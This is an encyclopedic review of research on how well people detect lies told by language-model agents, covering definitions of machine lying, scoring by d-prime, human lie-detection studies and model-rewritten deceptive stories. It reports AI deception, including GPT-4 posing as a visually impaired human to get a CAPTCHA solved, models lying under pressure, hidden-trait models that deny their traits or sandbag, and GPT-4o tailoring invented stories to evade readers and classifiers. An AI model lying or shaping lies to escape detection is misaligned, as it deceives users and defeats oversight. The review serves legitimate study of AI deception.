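# Human accuracy at detecting lies told by language-model agents

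## What counts as a lie by a language model, and how detection is scored

Human accuracy at detecting lies told by language-model agents is the share of correct verdicts people reach when they judge whether an AI system is telling them the truth. A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large body of text that writes replies to what people type. It acts as an agent when it pursues a goal over several turns or actions, such as haggling over a price or playing a game against people, and a false statement can serve that goal. For example, *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) recounts how OpenAI's model GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors) by claiming to be a human with a visual impairment.

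Psychologists have long tested how well people detect each other's lies, and researchers who study lies by language models have adopted much of their method. But these researchers can't assume that a model believes or intends anything the way a person does, so they have to decide which of its statements count as lies. They also have to choose among several ways of counting correct verdicts. Any figure for human accuracy depends on both decisions.

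### Lies, errors and misleading truths

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional philosophical definition of lying as making a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it. The definition depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. A politician who sincerely announces that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied, even if there are none. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there. Under this definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

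An error is a false statement that the speaker believes. A language model's typical error is a fabrication, or "hallucination", in which it cites a court case or publication that does not exist, although nobody prompted it to mislead.

People can also mislead without saying anything false. Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this a palter. Neither paltering nor keeping silent is a lie on the traditional definition, though some writers count both because they define lying as any deliberate attempt to create a false belief. The distinction matters to the judge, the person deciding whether a statement or a speaker is lying, because checking a palter sentence by sentence finds nothing false. In *Truthful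 AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) wanted AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements too, but proposed enforceable standards only for falsehoods because they thought the wider notion was too vague to enforce.

Statements made without regard to whether they are true fit none of these categories. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) borrows this concept from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and reports that training a model on human ratings of its answers makes the problem significantly worse. A model indifferent to truth may well produce a false statement that it could have corrected if asked plainly, which counts as a lie under the working definition most researchers use for models.

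### The working definition and the dispute over intention

Researchers count a false statement as a lie when independent evidence shows that the model can give the true answer, because a model's own report of what it believes is weak evidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues asked each model factual questions under ordinary conditions, kept the ones it answered correctly, and counted later wrong answers to those questions as lies. They also wrote questions about fictional characters and supplied the answers in the prompt, so that any departure from those answers was unambiguous.

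Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first put each model in a scenario that gave it a reason to say something false about a fact. Then they removed the pressure and asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the neutral answers disagreed, they recorded that the model had no belief on the point. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answers, and they classed neutral answers that contradicted the facts as errors.

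Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Simply counting falsehoods would have obscured this pattern. The labels are somewhat noisy, as the automated procedure agreed with the researchers 86.4% of the time on 150 examples they classified by hand.

None of this establishes an intention to deceive, which the traditional definition requires. Ren and colleagues include intention in their definition, but they build it into the scenarios and do not check for it in the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it out because nobody has a clear account of what intention means for a language model. They did find some hallmarks of human lying. The false answers were nearly always plausible, and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases when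 asked follow-up questions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both a deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) infers belief and intention from behaviour alone, and *The Secret Agenda* (2025) takes no position on belief. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers reject the requirement even for humans, arguing that a person can lie without meaning to deceive.

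Evans and colleagues dropped the belief requirement as well. They call an AI system's statement a lie if it is false and some process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. They argue that the harm to the listener is the same whether or not the system "believes" the statement. They also argue that any standard based on belief has a loophole, because training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could produce a system that sincerely holds the falsehood.

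Some critics object to saying that language models lie at all. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it, whereas a language model recombines strings of characters whose meaning cannot matter to it. Any interests and knowledge, the paper argues, belong to the organisation that deploys the model. This is a stronger objection to loose talk of scheming machines than to the working definition, which requires only that the model give the right answer in one setting and a wrong one in another. Anyone can check that without settling what goes on inside the model.

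*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes conditioned deception from tactical deception. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining works, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably conditioned, like the dog. To tell which kind a behaviour is, an experimenter has to vary what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes, and few studies do this. A person reads the same false sentence in either case, but an agent that adapts its story to the listener's doubts may be much harder to catch than one that repeats a trained response, so accuracy on one kind may not carry over to the other.

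### Facts, intentions and values

Lies also differ in what they are about, and this decides how well anyone can establish the truth behind them.

Lies are easiest to identify when they concern facts, because the experimenter can look up the answer and test separately whether the model gives it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for an agent in a multi-turn dialogue with a customer. It first uses a neutral probe to confirm that the agent knows what the customer is owed, then gives the agent an incentive to deny it, and scores only the rounds that pass the probe. But a model's answer outside a conversation may not describe its state during one. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a rival system, they found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. They concluded that the instruction had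 probably changed what the model took itself to be, which would make "I am Qwen" closer to an error than a lie. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have that effect.

Claims about intentions concern what the agent will do or is trying to do. They can't be checked against a reference work, so experimenters compare them with what the agent does later. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents in a game about a shared environment announce their next move, then checked each announcement against the move that followed. The announcements were dishonest 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did. Most of the dishonest ones were bluffs (announcing an attack and not making it) or diversions (attacking someone other than the announced target). Most people would probably call a diversion misleading, but a mismatch alone doesn't show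 that the agent lied, because it may have changed its plan between turns.

Smith and colleagues regard an action that contradicts an assertion as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. A model that only talks gives an observer little evidence of this kind. In some experiments, the designer avoids this problem by assigning the agent a goal, for instance by telling it that it is the traitor in a game. The agent's goal is then known, provided it has adopted the one it was given.

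Claims about values are the hardest to judge, such as an assistant's assurance that it puts the customer's interests ahead of the seller's or that it has no agenda of its own. Researchers who study animals can largely take the animals' drives for granted and infer their beliefs from what they do. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of drives for language models, so the goals and the beliefs are both unknown and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

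One way around this is to train the trait into the model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to act on a hidden trait and deny it when asked. Some dodge requests that could increase animal suffering, such as those for meat recipes, and others discreetly promote themselves over rival systems. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning before its answer showed the trait. Because they had also trained the models on such reasoning, it might not reflect what drives the answers, so they ran further tests on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that secretly takes every user to be female should choose feminine endings when it translates a user's sentence into French, and the better of the two base models behaved as intended in 78% of such cases. But they ran these tests only on the models with a hidden belief about gender and those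 that deliberately underperform at mathematics, so the written reasoning is the only evidence for the traits that most resemble values.

Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge a circularity. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies already requires detecting a lie, so the test set includes only lies that someone can expose in at least one setting. No accuracy figure covers lies about values that nobody can expose.

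### Scoring a judge

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the experimenter's labels. Truth accuracy is the share of truths that the judge calls truths, and lie accuracy is the share of lies that the judge calls lies. The two usually differ because most people have a truth bias, meaning they call more statements true than false regardless of whether the statements are true.

Suppose a judge correctly identifies 60% of truths and 50% of lies. Overall accuracy then depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. Out of 1,000 statements, the judge classifies 590 correctly if 100 are lies and 550 correctly if 500 are lies.

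| | Half are lies | One in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies | 250 of 500 | 50 of 100 |
| Truths called lies | 200 of 500 | 360 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 59% |
| Accusations that are correct | 56% | 12% |
| d-prime | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The judge is equally skilled in both columns. Accuracy is higher in the second because it has more truths, and this judge does better on truths. But seven out of eight accusations there are against honest speakers, so an accusation tells us little. Someone who called every statement true would score 90% in the second setting without detecting any lies. Most experiments show people equal numbers of truths and lies, so their accuracy figures do not apply to settings where lies are rare.

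The last row separates skill from bias. It comes from signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use for any task in which people must say whether something is present:

d-prime = z(lies called lies) − z(truths called lies)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.4 becomes about −0.25, so the judge's d-prime is 0 − (−0.25), or about 0.25. A d-prime of 0 means the judge calls lies and truths "lies" equally often, which is chance performance. A judge who catches about 69% of lies and wrongly calls about 31% of honest statements lies has a d-prime of about 1.

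A second judge might be more trusting, catching only 30% of lies but getting 78% of truths right. This judge's accuracy is 54% when half the statements are lies and 73% when a tenth are. The d-prime is again about 0.25, so the second judge is no better than the first at telling lies from truths. The second judge's large advantage in accuracy when a tenth of the statements are lies comes from accusing less often.

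Cooney and colleagues use a simpler correction for their automated detectors, balanced accuracy, which is the average of lie accuracy and truth accuracy. It does not depend on the base rate either, but it can change slightly when a judge becomes more trusting without becoming more or less skilled. Truth bias should also be reported separately. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), which used language models as the judges, found that the combination of dataset and guiding theory affected truth bias considerably more than it affected accuracy. Interpreting a d-prime also requires knowing which question the judges answered. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) computes hits and false alarms for people guessing whether they are talking to a machine, and a person might be good at that but very bad at noticing when the machine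 lies.

In some experiments, the judge sees two speakers, one of whom is lying, and has to pick the liar. Truth bias doesn't affect the result, because the judge cannot call both speakers honest. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, both of the invented judges would pick the liar in about 57% of pairs. But the judge knows from the question that someone is lying, so these experiments measure how well people tell liars from honest speakers when they are already looking for a lie. They provide little evidence about whether people would have become suspicious on their own.

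### Three views of machine lies

Researchers and commentators hold roughly three views. One is that people miss machine lies for the same reasons they miss human ones. On this view, people are poor lie detectors in general, and they believe what they hear without considering that it might be false until something makes them suspicious, as the communication scholar Timothy Levine argues in his truth-default theory. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties among the possible triggers for suspicion.

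Another view is that a language model's lies should be harder to catch than a person's, because a model writes fluently and confidently whether its claim is true or false.

The third, more hopeful view is that machine lies leave traces that attentive people could use. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that a simple statistical classifier could detect whether a model had just lied, based on its yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. This doesn't show that people can do the same, and when Cooney and colleagues tried the approach on models trained to conceal a trait, it did no better than chance.

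Experiments can supply evidence on much of the disagreement. The second and third views make opposite predictions about whether the text carries cues, which are features such as detail, hedging or length that differ between lies and truths. The first view depends heavily on whether people presume that a machine is honest, as they do with a person, or are wary from the start. Under all three views, it matters whether people can check what the machine tells them, because a judge who can look up the answer doesn't need cues. It is also unclear whether instructed lies, which a model tells because the experimenter asked for or permitted them, represent the lies an agent tells because lying helps it reach its goal. Instructed lies are much easier to collect, but if they are easier or harder to spot, the measured accuracy will be off by an unknown amount.

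## The view that people miss machine lies for the same reasons they miss human ones

Psychologists have tested people's ability to spot lies since at least the 1940s, and have usually found that they do barely better than chance. Those who expect the same result with machines argue that the causes have little to do with the speaker being human. They say that lies look much like truths whoever tells them, and that listeners tend to believe what they are told. If both points hold for a language model's lies, people should miss them about as often as they miss human ones.

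### How well people detect human lies

The standard figures come from a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2006), *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*. It pools the results of every English-language report they could find on how well people tell lies from truths in real time, without training, a polygraph or any other aid. It excludes studies in which the judges already knew the speakers. The remaining 206 documents cover 24,483 judges, who assessed 6,651 messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 people judged 16 messages of a little under a minute, each from a different stranger. Usually half of the messages were lies.

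On average, the judges were right 53.98% of the time. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%, and the results varied most among small studies. After Bond and DePaulo accounted for the random variation in small samples, the standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points. They think the occasional study that reports 70% is most likely due to luck.

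In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, did no better than people without that experience at judging the same messages. A later analysis by the same two researchers looked for people who were unusually good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best scorer reached about 75%, no higher than the top score expected if that many people had all guessed.

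Judges did much better on truths than on lies. In the 207 groups that allowed a separate count, they recognised 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies, and they called about 57% of all messages true. They therefore took 38.66% of truths for lies, which gives a d-prime of

z(0.4755) − z(0.3866) ≈ −0.06 − (−0.29) = 0.23

This is approximate, because the d-prime of pooled averages is not the same as the average of each group's d-prime. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d-prime group by group and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. With any of these figures, a typical lie seems less honest than a typical truth by under a quarter of a standard deviation.

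On another standard measure, Bond and DePaulo found that people's ability to tell lies from truths is a larger effect than roughly 60% of those social psychologists study. That ability is still far too weak to support a verdict on any single statement.

### Why judges fail

One explanation for these results is that people look for the wrong signs. Another is that there are few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, set the two against each other using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people infer something hidden from things they can observe. A doctor infers a disease from symptoms, and a judge infers a lie from cues. The judge's accuracy depends on how well the cues predict lying, how consistently the judge responds to cues, and how closely the judge's use of them matches their real connection with lying. Hartwig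 and Bond expressed each of these as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and multiplied them:

accuracy = predictability of lies × predictability of verdicts × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The smallest number on the right is the predictability of lies. A judge who used the cues perfectly would raise accuracy only to 0.36. If judges stayed as they are but lies became as predictable from cues as the things people judge in other fields, where the average is 0.80, accuracy would be about 0.47. By this estimate, clearer cues would improve accuracy more than better judges would.

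Hartwig and Bond calculated the match from the other three numbers rather than measuring it directly. They assumed that whatever the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain about verdicts. When they relaxed this assumption, using values from other fields, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. That is still high, and the weakness of the cues remains the main limit on accuracy.

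The finding surprised researchers because people's stated beliefs about liars are mostly wrong. In a survey of 58 countries, the belief that liars avoid eye contact was the most common one in 51 of them, although liars look away no more than honest people do. But people barely act on this belief. Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly each of 57 cues goes with lying and how strongly it goes with a verdict of lying. These are some of the correlations:

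| Cue | With lying | With a verdict of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Logical structure | −0.16 | −0.34 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Uncertain-sounding voice | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Apparent competence | −0.02 | −0.59 |

A negative number in the middle column means that liars show less of the cue. In the right-hand column, it means that judges suspect people who show less of it. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably took as a sign of lying when it pointed to honesty, or the reverse. Judges mostly rely on sensible cues but give them too much weight. The average cue was nearly three times as strongly related to verdicts as to lying.

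Apparent competence doesn't fit this reassuring picture. It influenced people's judgments more than any other cue, yet it was unrelated to lying in the three samples where it was measured (90 speakers in total). People are more likely to judge a speaker honest if the speaker sounds competent, and language models usually do.

Teaching judges the right cues achieves little, as we would expect if they already use roughly the right ones. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which training in real cues and training in made-up cues both improved performance slightly.

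One explanation for why the cues to human lies are weak applies fairly easily to machines. Liars and honest people both want to be believed, so both try to seem credible. An agent trying to close a sale has the same reason to sound convincing whether its claim is true or false. Judges also lose little useful information when a machine has no face or voice. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who saw only a speaker's face could not tell lies from truths. Those who read a transcript did about as well as those who watched a recording with sound, and better than those who watched a silent one.

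### Truth-default theory

Weak cues explain why people are poor at telling lies from truths, but not why they err on the side of belief. Levine's truth-default theory explains this bias, starting from how rare lies are. Most people tell the truth unless it stands in the way of something they want, and a few prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. Someone who believes everything will therefore be right most of the time and avoid the trouble of checking. So people normally take in what they hear without considering whether it is true. This is different from deciding that a speaker is honest, because the listener hasn't decided anything.

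A listener goes on believing a speaker until a trigger, such as a story that contradicts itself, is strong enough to make the listener suspicious. The listener then starts to weigh the evidence.

Levine proposes a further threshold: a suspicious listener concludes that a statement is a lie only when the evidence against it is strong enough, and otherwise stays undecided or gradually goes back to believing the speaker. This threshold depends partly on which mistake the listener fears more. Schindler and Reinhard (2015), in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, point out that wrongly accusing a friend can end the friendship, whereas a police officer may think it much worse to believe a liar. They cite studies in which police officers and prisoners leaned towards calling messages false.

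A lower threshold for calling something a lie catches more lies but also wrongly accuses more honest speakers. Studies of suspicion have produced mixed results, but Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, conclude from them that suspicious judges often do better on lies and worse on truths. They also ran two experiments in which some people watched videos of liars and truth-tellers with narrowed eyes, which had made people in a pilot study less trusting. This mainly made them worse at recognising the truth, partly because they relied more on false beliefs about how liars behave. This evidence suggests that telling people to be on their guard changes which mistakes they make but doesn't make them much better at telling lies from truths.

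Laboratory experiments therefore probably underestimate how trusting people are, because asking for a verdict itself triggers suspicion. Bond and DePaulo make the same point about their own finding that people judged 57% of messages true. They also cite a study in which people who described how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people.

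#### A few transparent liars

People's accuracy at detecting lies is slightly but reliably above 50%, which is odd if most lies are indistinguishable from truths. Levine's explanation is that a small number of people lie so badly that nearly all judges catch them, while judges can only guess about everyone else.

If judges caught every transparent liar and disbelieved the other liars 39% of the time, the same rate at which they disbelieve honest speakers, only about one liar in seven would have to be transparent to produce Bond and DePaulo's average lie accuracy of 47.55%. This is only an illustration, since real transparency comes in degrees. But Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, note that Bond and DePaulo's later analysis also suggests the outcome may depend more on the liar's skill than on the judge's.

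This explanation is a problem for the view that the nature of the speaker makes little difference. A crowd of human speakers will include some bad liars, but one language model talking to a million people is closer to a single speaker, and its lies may well share the same strengths and flaws. If none of its lies show detectable signs, judges should do no better than chance, and if all of them do, judges should do very well. Defenders of the view can reply that accuracy has hardly changed whether the speakers were motivated or unmotivated, prepared or unprepared. But those speakers were all human, so defenders are assuming part of what they need to show.

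#### How accuracy changes with the share of lies

Levine and Hee Sun Park, another communication scholar, put the effect of the base rate on accuracy into a simple model, a weighted average:

accuracy = truth accuracy × share of truths + lie accuracy × share of lies

With Bond and DePaulo's averages, accuracy is 61.34% minus 13.79 points times the share of statements that are lies. It is about 60% when a tenth of the statements are lies, 54% when half are, and 48% when all are.

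The model assumes that judges stay equally trusting no matter how many lies they hear. Bond and DePaulo, who quote a similar range of 60% to 48%, doubt that this holds outside the laboratory. They argue that people have some idea of where lies are common, and that liars can choose the places where people are most trusting.

### Written messages and the reluctance to accuse

Most of Bond and DePaulo's judges watched recordings, whereas people usually read what language models write. More recent studies suggest that the general pattern also holds for written messages. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock collected nearly 1,000 judgments by people and language models of whether messages were true. The people were right 50–53% of the time, depending on the wording of the question, and judged 59–64% of messages true.

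von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, worked with written statements only. They asked people to describe something they really planned to do the next weekend, and then to describe a false plan. A writer whose false plan fooled a later reader earned £2. The researchers then showed one statement each to 510 judges and paid them £0.50 for a correct verdict. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies, and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

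They accused the writer only 19% of the time, and their overall accuracy was 46%, not reliably different from chance. The published percentages imply that they caught about 16% of the lies and accepted about 77% of the truths. Only 41% of their accusations were correct, so they weren't saving accusations for cases where they had good grounds.

The truth default alone can't explain this. The researchers had told the judges that half of the statements were lies and had asked them for a verdict, so the judges already had the possibility of lying in mind. Von Schenk and colleagues think the social consequences of accusing someone are a better explanation. An unfounded accusation harms the accused, and the accuser may have to answer for it.

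The study's other conditions fit this explanation. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) trained on the statements was right 67% of the time. When every judge saw its prediction, accusations rose to 30% and accuracy to 56%, but judges still accused the writer in only 40% of the cases where it predicted a lie. In another condition, judges could pay £0.05 to see the prediction, and about a third did. When it predicted a lie, 85% of these judges accused the writer. Perhaps asking for advice makes people feel less responsible for acting on it, though people willing to pay for a prediction may also trust it more to begin with.

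These results suggest that some people who call a statement true may doubt it but not think it worth accusing anyone, which the pooled averages don't show. Accusing a program harms nobody's reputation, so if politeness and fear of doing harm account for much of the truth bias, people should be more willing to accuse a machine of lying than to accuse a person, even if they are no better at detecting its lies.

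### Objections

#### People may be using context sensibly

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, explains the truth bias differently, describing people as "adaptive lie detectors" who fall back on what they know about the situation when a speaker gives few useful clues. Since most people are honest in most situations, "true" is usually the best guess. Where people expect lies, the same reasoning leads them to guess "false". Levine instead holds that people start out believing, before they make any guess.

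The police officers and prisoners who leaned towards "false" fit Street's account well, but Levine can also explain them by treating their surroundings as a constant source of triggers. The two accounts predict almost the same behaviour in everyday life, and differ only when someone knows that lies are common but has no particular reason to doubt this speaker. The weekend experiment comes close to that case. Judges who knew only that half of the statements were lies should have accused the writer about half of the time if they were guessing from context, and they did so far less often. But the drawbacks of accusing someone could have outweighed what they knew about the base rate, and a version of Street's account that included those drawbacks would be consistent with the result.

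Street's and Levine's accounts both imply that people have little ability to separate lies from truths when the clues are weak. Applied to machines, the accounts differ mainly on bias, or how trusting people will be. Street's predicts that a person who has read that chatbots make things up will call more of a chatbot's statements false from the start, while Levine's predicts that the person will go on believing the chatbot until something in the conversation raises a doubt.

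#### Knowledge of the situation raises accuracy

The other main objection comes from Levine's own research. In studies he ran with colleagues, judges who knew something about the situation did much better than 54%. Stel and colleagues also list familiarity with the situation and information about its context among the things that raise accuracy. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* puts accuracy at around 70% for people who use structured methods of analysing statements, or interview methods that prompt liars to reveal themselves.

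Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which everyone had touched a briefcase, but only some had stolen a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by mentioning fingerprints on the briefcase, thieves and innocent people alike gave a plausible reason for having touched it, and judges could not tell them apart. When the interviewer instead asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, thieves often denied having been near it, which contradicted the fingerprint evidence.

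Levine doesn't regard results like this as evidence against his theory. In his view, the 54% figure describes people who have only a stranger's words and manner to go on, and comparing a story with a known fact is a different and easier task. The reply is fair, but it greatly narrows the claim that people are poor lie detectors, limiting it to cases where experimenters take away the things people would normally use. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that judges in the experiments they analyzed had to decide on the spot, with no chance to gather more information, and usually knew nothing about the speaker's incentives.

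Many people who use a language-model agent are better able to spot a lie than those judges. A customer may know what she ordered and what the shop promised her, and can look up the price elsewhere. Others are less able to, because they asked the agent about something they didn't know.

#### Text may contain cues that people miss

In the weekend experiment, the classifier got 67% right on statements where unaided people got 46%, so the text must have contained usable information. This suggests that the cues were stronger than the judges' results imply and that the judges were partly at fault for their low accuracy. The predictability of lies averaged 0.36 across Hartwig and Bond's samples, but it ranged from 0.24 to 0.65 in the middle half of them.

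Defenders of the view can answer that the comparison is unequal. The researchers trained the classifier on about 1,200 correctly labeled statements of the same kind, whereas each judge read a single statement. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* also notes that such classifiers transfer poorly from one kind of statement to another, so they may be learning how people write about invented weekends more than how people lie. But someone who uses the same chatbot every day for months reads a great deal of text from one source and sometimes finds out afterwards which of its claims were false. If machine lies have regular features, that person has a better chance of learning them than the judges had.

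### What the view predicts for machine lies

If people judge statements from a language model, half of them lies, with no means of checking them, this view predicts accuracy of about 54% and a d-prime of about 0.2. It also predicts a truth bias, with judges accepting roughly 60% of the truths and catching slightly less than half of the lies. In ordinary use, where nobody asks whether the machine is lying, people should notice even fewer lies. Professional lie-catchers should do no better than anyone else, and a general warning that the system may lie should increase both correct and false accusations.

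Talking with the agent shouldn't help much either. Wright and colleagues complain that only 9% of the samples in Bond and DePaulo's analysis involved real interaction between speaker and judge. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that conversation makes people more trusting without making them more accurate. People who took part in the conversation judged 65% of messages true, compared with about 56% for onlookers, but in controlled comparisons they were not reliably better at telling lies from truths.

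People should be better able to detect lies if they have knowledge from outside the message, such as a record of what the agent did, a source that contradicts its claim, or information about what its operator gains if the user believes it. But they also have to be willing to use that knowledge, and many of the judges who saw the classifier's predictions ignored them.

The predictions about sensitivity and bias can fail separately. If people are warier of machines than of each other, the truth bias could shrink or disappear while d-prime stayed at 0.2. Accuracy would still be about 54% when half of the statements were lies, and the claim that the cues are weak would not be affected. A d-prime well above 0.2 from people who saw only the text would be evidence against the view itself, because it would mean that machine lies differ from truths in ways that human lies mostly don't. A d-prime of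 zero could mean that people do slightly better than chance on human lies only because a few people lie badly, and that the machine never does.

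## The view that fluent machine text makes lies harder to catch

Some people accept that human lies are hard to spot and expect machine lies to be harder still. Judges do slightly better than chance at spotting human lies, and on this view that may be because inventing a story leaves signs in its wording. If so, and if a language model can write an invented story as easily as a true one, a lie it has written or polished should lack those signs, and judges should do no better than chance.

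### How inventing a story might change its wording

Psychologists who study the wording of lies often begin with the Undeutsch hypothesis, the idea that accounts of real experiences differ in form and content from invented ones. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) describes four theories of how they differ.

According to reality monitoring, a theory about memory, a true account should contain plenty of sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, because the person remembers them. An invented account should contain more words about thinking, because the person had to reason the event out. When researchers combine these features into one score, true and invented accounts differ by about 0.55 standard deviations.

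According to cognitive load theory, a liar has to make up facts, keep them consistent and seem credible all at once, which should leave less capacity for the writing itself. Lies should therefore be shorter and simpler. They should also contain fewer words such as "but", "except" and "without", because drawing distinctions takes effort.

According to the verifiability approach, liars avoid details that someone could check, such as named companions, receipts and phone calls. The distancing theory holds that liars use "I" and "me" less often because they are uncomfortable with what they are saying.

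Two stories from a collection called Hippocorpus show the kind of difference these theories describe, though most pairs are much harder to tell apart. Both writers worked from the same summary, in which a couple goes to a concert, meets friends and watches the sunset. The writer who had been there mentions the drive to Denver, the banjos and mandolins, a pastel pink sky and the musician Phil Lesh. The writer who imagined it names neither the place nor the performer, and calls the boyfriend "so incredibly romantic" and the music "so incredibly beautiful".

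### Why a model's lies should lack these signs

A language model has never been to a concert, so when it describes one, details such as banjos and a pink sky come from patterns in its training text. It can produce them just as readily for a concert that never took place, and inventing a few paragraphs doesn't strain it. So neither missing memories nor mental effort should make its false statements read differently from its true ones.

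Fluent machine text could help a lie go undetected in two situations. A person might write a lie and have a model polish it, so that readers see the polished lie alongside truths that people wrote themselves. Or an agent might write the lie itself, in a conversation where it also wrote all the true statements. If the argument is right, the cues that give away a lie disappear in both cases.

Fluency might make readers more trusting as well as removing cues to lying. The judges in Hartwig and Bond's data trusted competent speakers, so if polished prose sounds competent, readers should believe more of it, whether it is true or false. That would increase truth bias, whereas losing the cues would reduce sensitivity, so an experiment has to separate the two effects.

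The verifiability approach fits machines less well than the other theories. It holds that human liars leave out checkable details because they fear someone will check them. A model that fabricates a court case supplies the names, the year and the reference number, all of which a lawyer can look up. If models lie the way they fabricate, their lies will contain more of the details that suggest honesty. Readers who relied on their impressions would then be easier to fool, but anyone who looked up the details would catch the lie.

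### When people judge stories that a model has rewritten

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, took 505 stories from Hippocorpus, 243 true and 262 invented. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rewrite the invented ones to seem truthful and left the true ones unchanged. In one version, they gave the model no further guidance. In another, they explained that liars avoid checkable details and told the model to add details that nobody could check.

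They then recruited 981 people to rate ten stories each, and averaged about three ratings for every story. Some participants rated how truthful the stories seemed. Others rated only how detailed they were, because earlier research had found that judging by detail alone raised people's accuracy from about 50% to between 65% and 70%. In a second experiment, 302 people rated detail only. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, rewrote the invented stories in two ways, one aimed at readers who take detail as a sign of truth and the other meant to fool a simple classifier that counts words.

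The table shows the gap between the ratings of true and invented stories, in standard deviations. Zero means people rated both alike, and a negative number means they rated the invented stories higher.

| Invented stories | Rated for truthfulness | Rated for detail |
|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Rewritten without guidance | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten with uncheckable details | −0.22 | 0.09 |
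| Rewritten for readers who look for detail | not tested | −0.04 |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | not tested | 0.36 |

The paper's abstract gives −0.07 and −0.04 as the results of rewriting aimed at human readers, and says that judgments dropped to chance. But −0.07 is the gap for the original inventions, before any model rewrote them. People who judged truthfulness directly were already at chance on the originals, so rewriting could not have caused their judgments to drop to chance.

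Only the people who rated detail could tell true stories from invented ones to begin with, and they did only slightly better than chance. A gap of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen true story got a higher rating than a randomly chosen invented one about 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. The earlier research had found a gap as large as 0.97. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that made-up autobiographical stories may be harder to judge than the statements in that research, which were about campus activities and were given in response to interview questions designed to elicit detail.

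Rewriting without guidance reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.21, but the margins of error overlap so much that the drop could easily be due to chance. The gap disappeared when the model was told what readers would look for. When the model aimed its rewriting at the classifier instead, the gap was 0.36, slightly larger than for the original stories in the first experiment.

This counts against the view that fluency is what hides a lie. GPT-4o wrote both versions in the second experiment, and nothing suggests that one was much less fluent than the other. How well the lies were hidden depended on whether GPT-4o was told to supply what readers would check for. The classifier's accuracy also depended on the target of the rewriting. It was 64% on the original stories, 63% when the rewriting was aimed at people, and 51% when it was aimed at the classifier.

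An agent trying to persuade someone may not need such instructions, since advice on telling a convincing story is common in the text that models learn from. But in that case the danger comes from a system that adapts to its audience and uses fluent prose only as a tool.

#### Did polish make the lies more believable?

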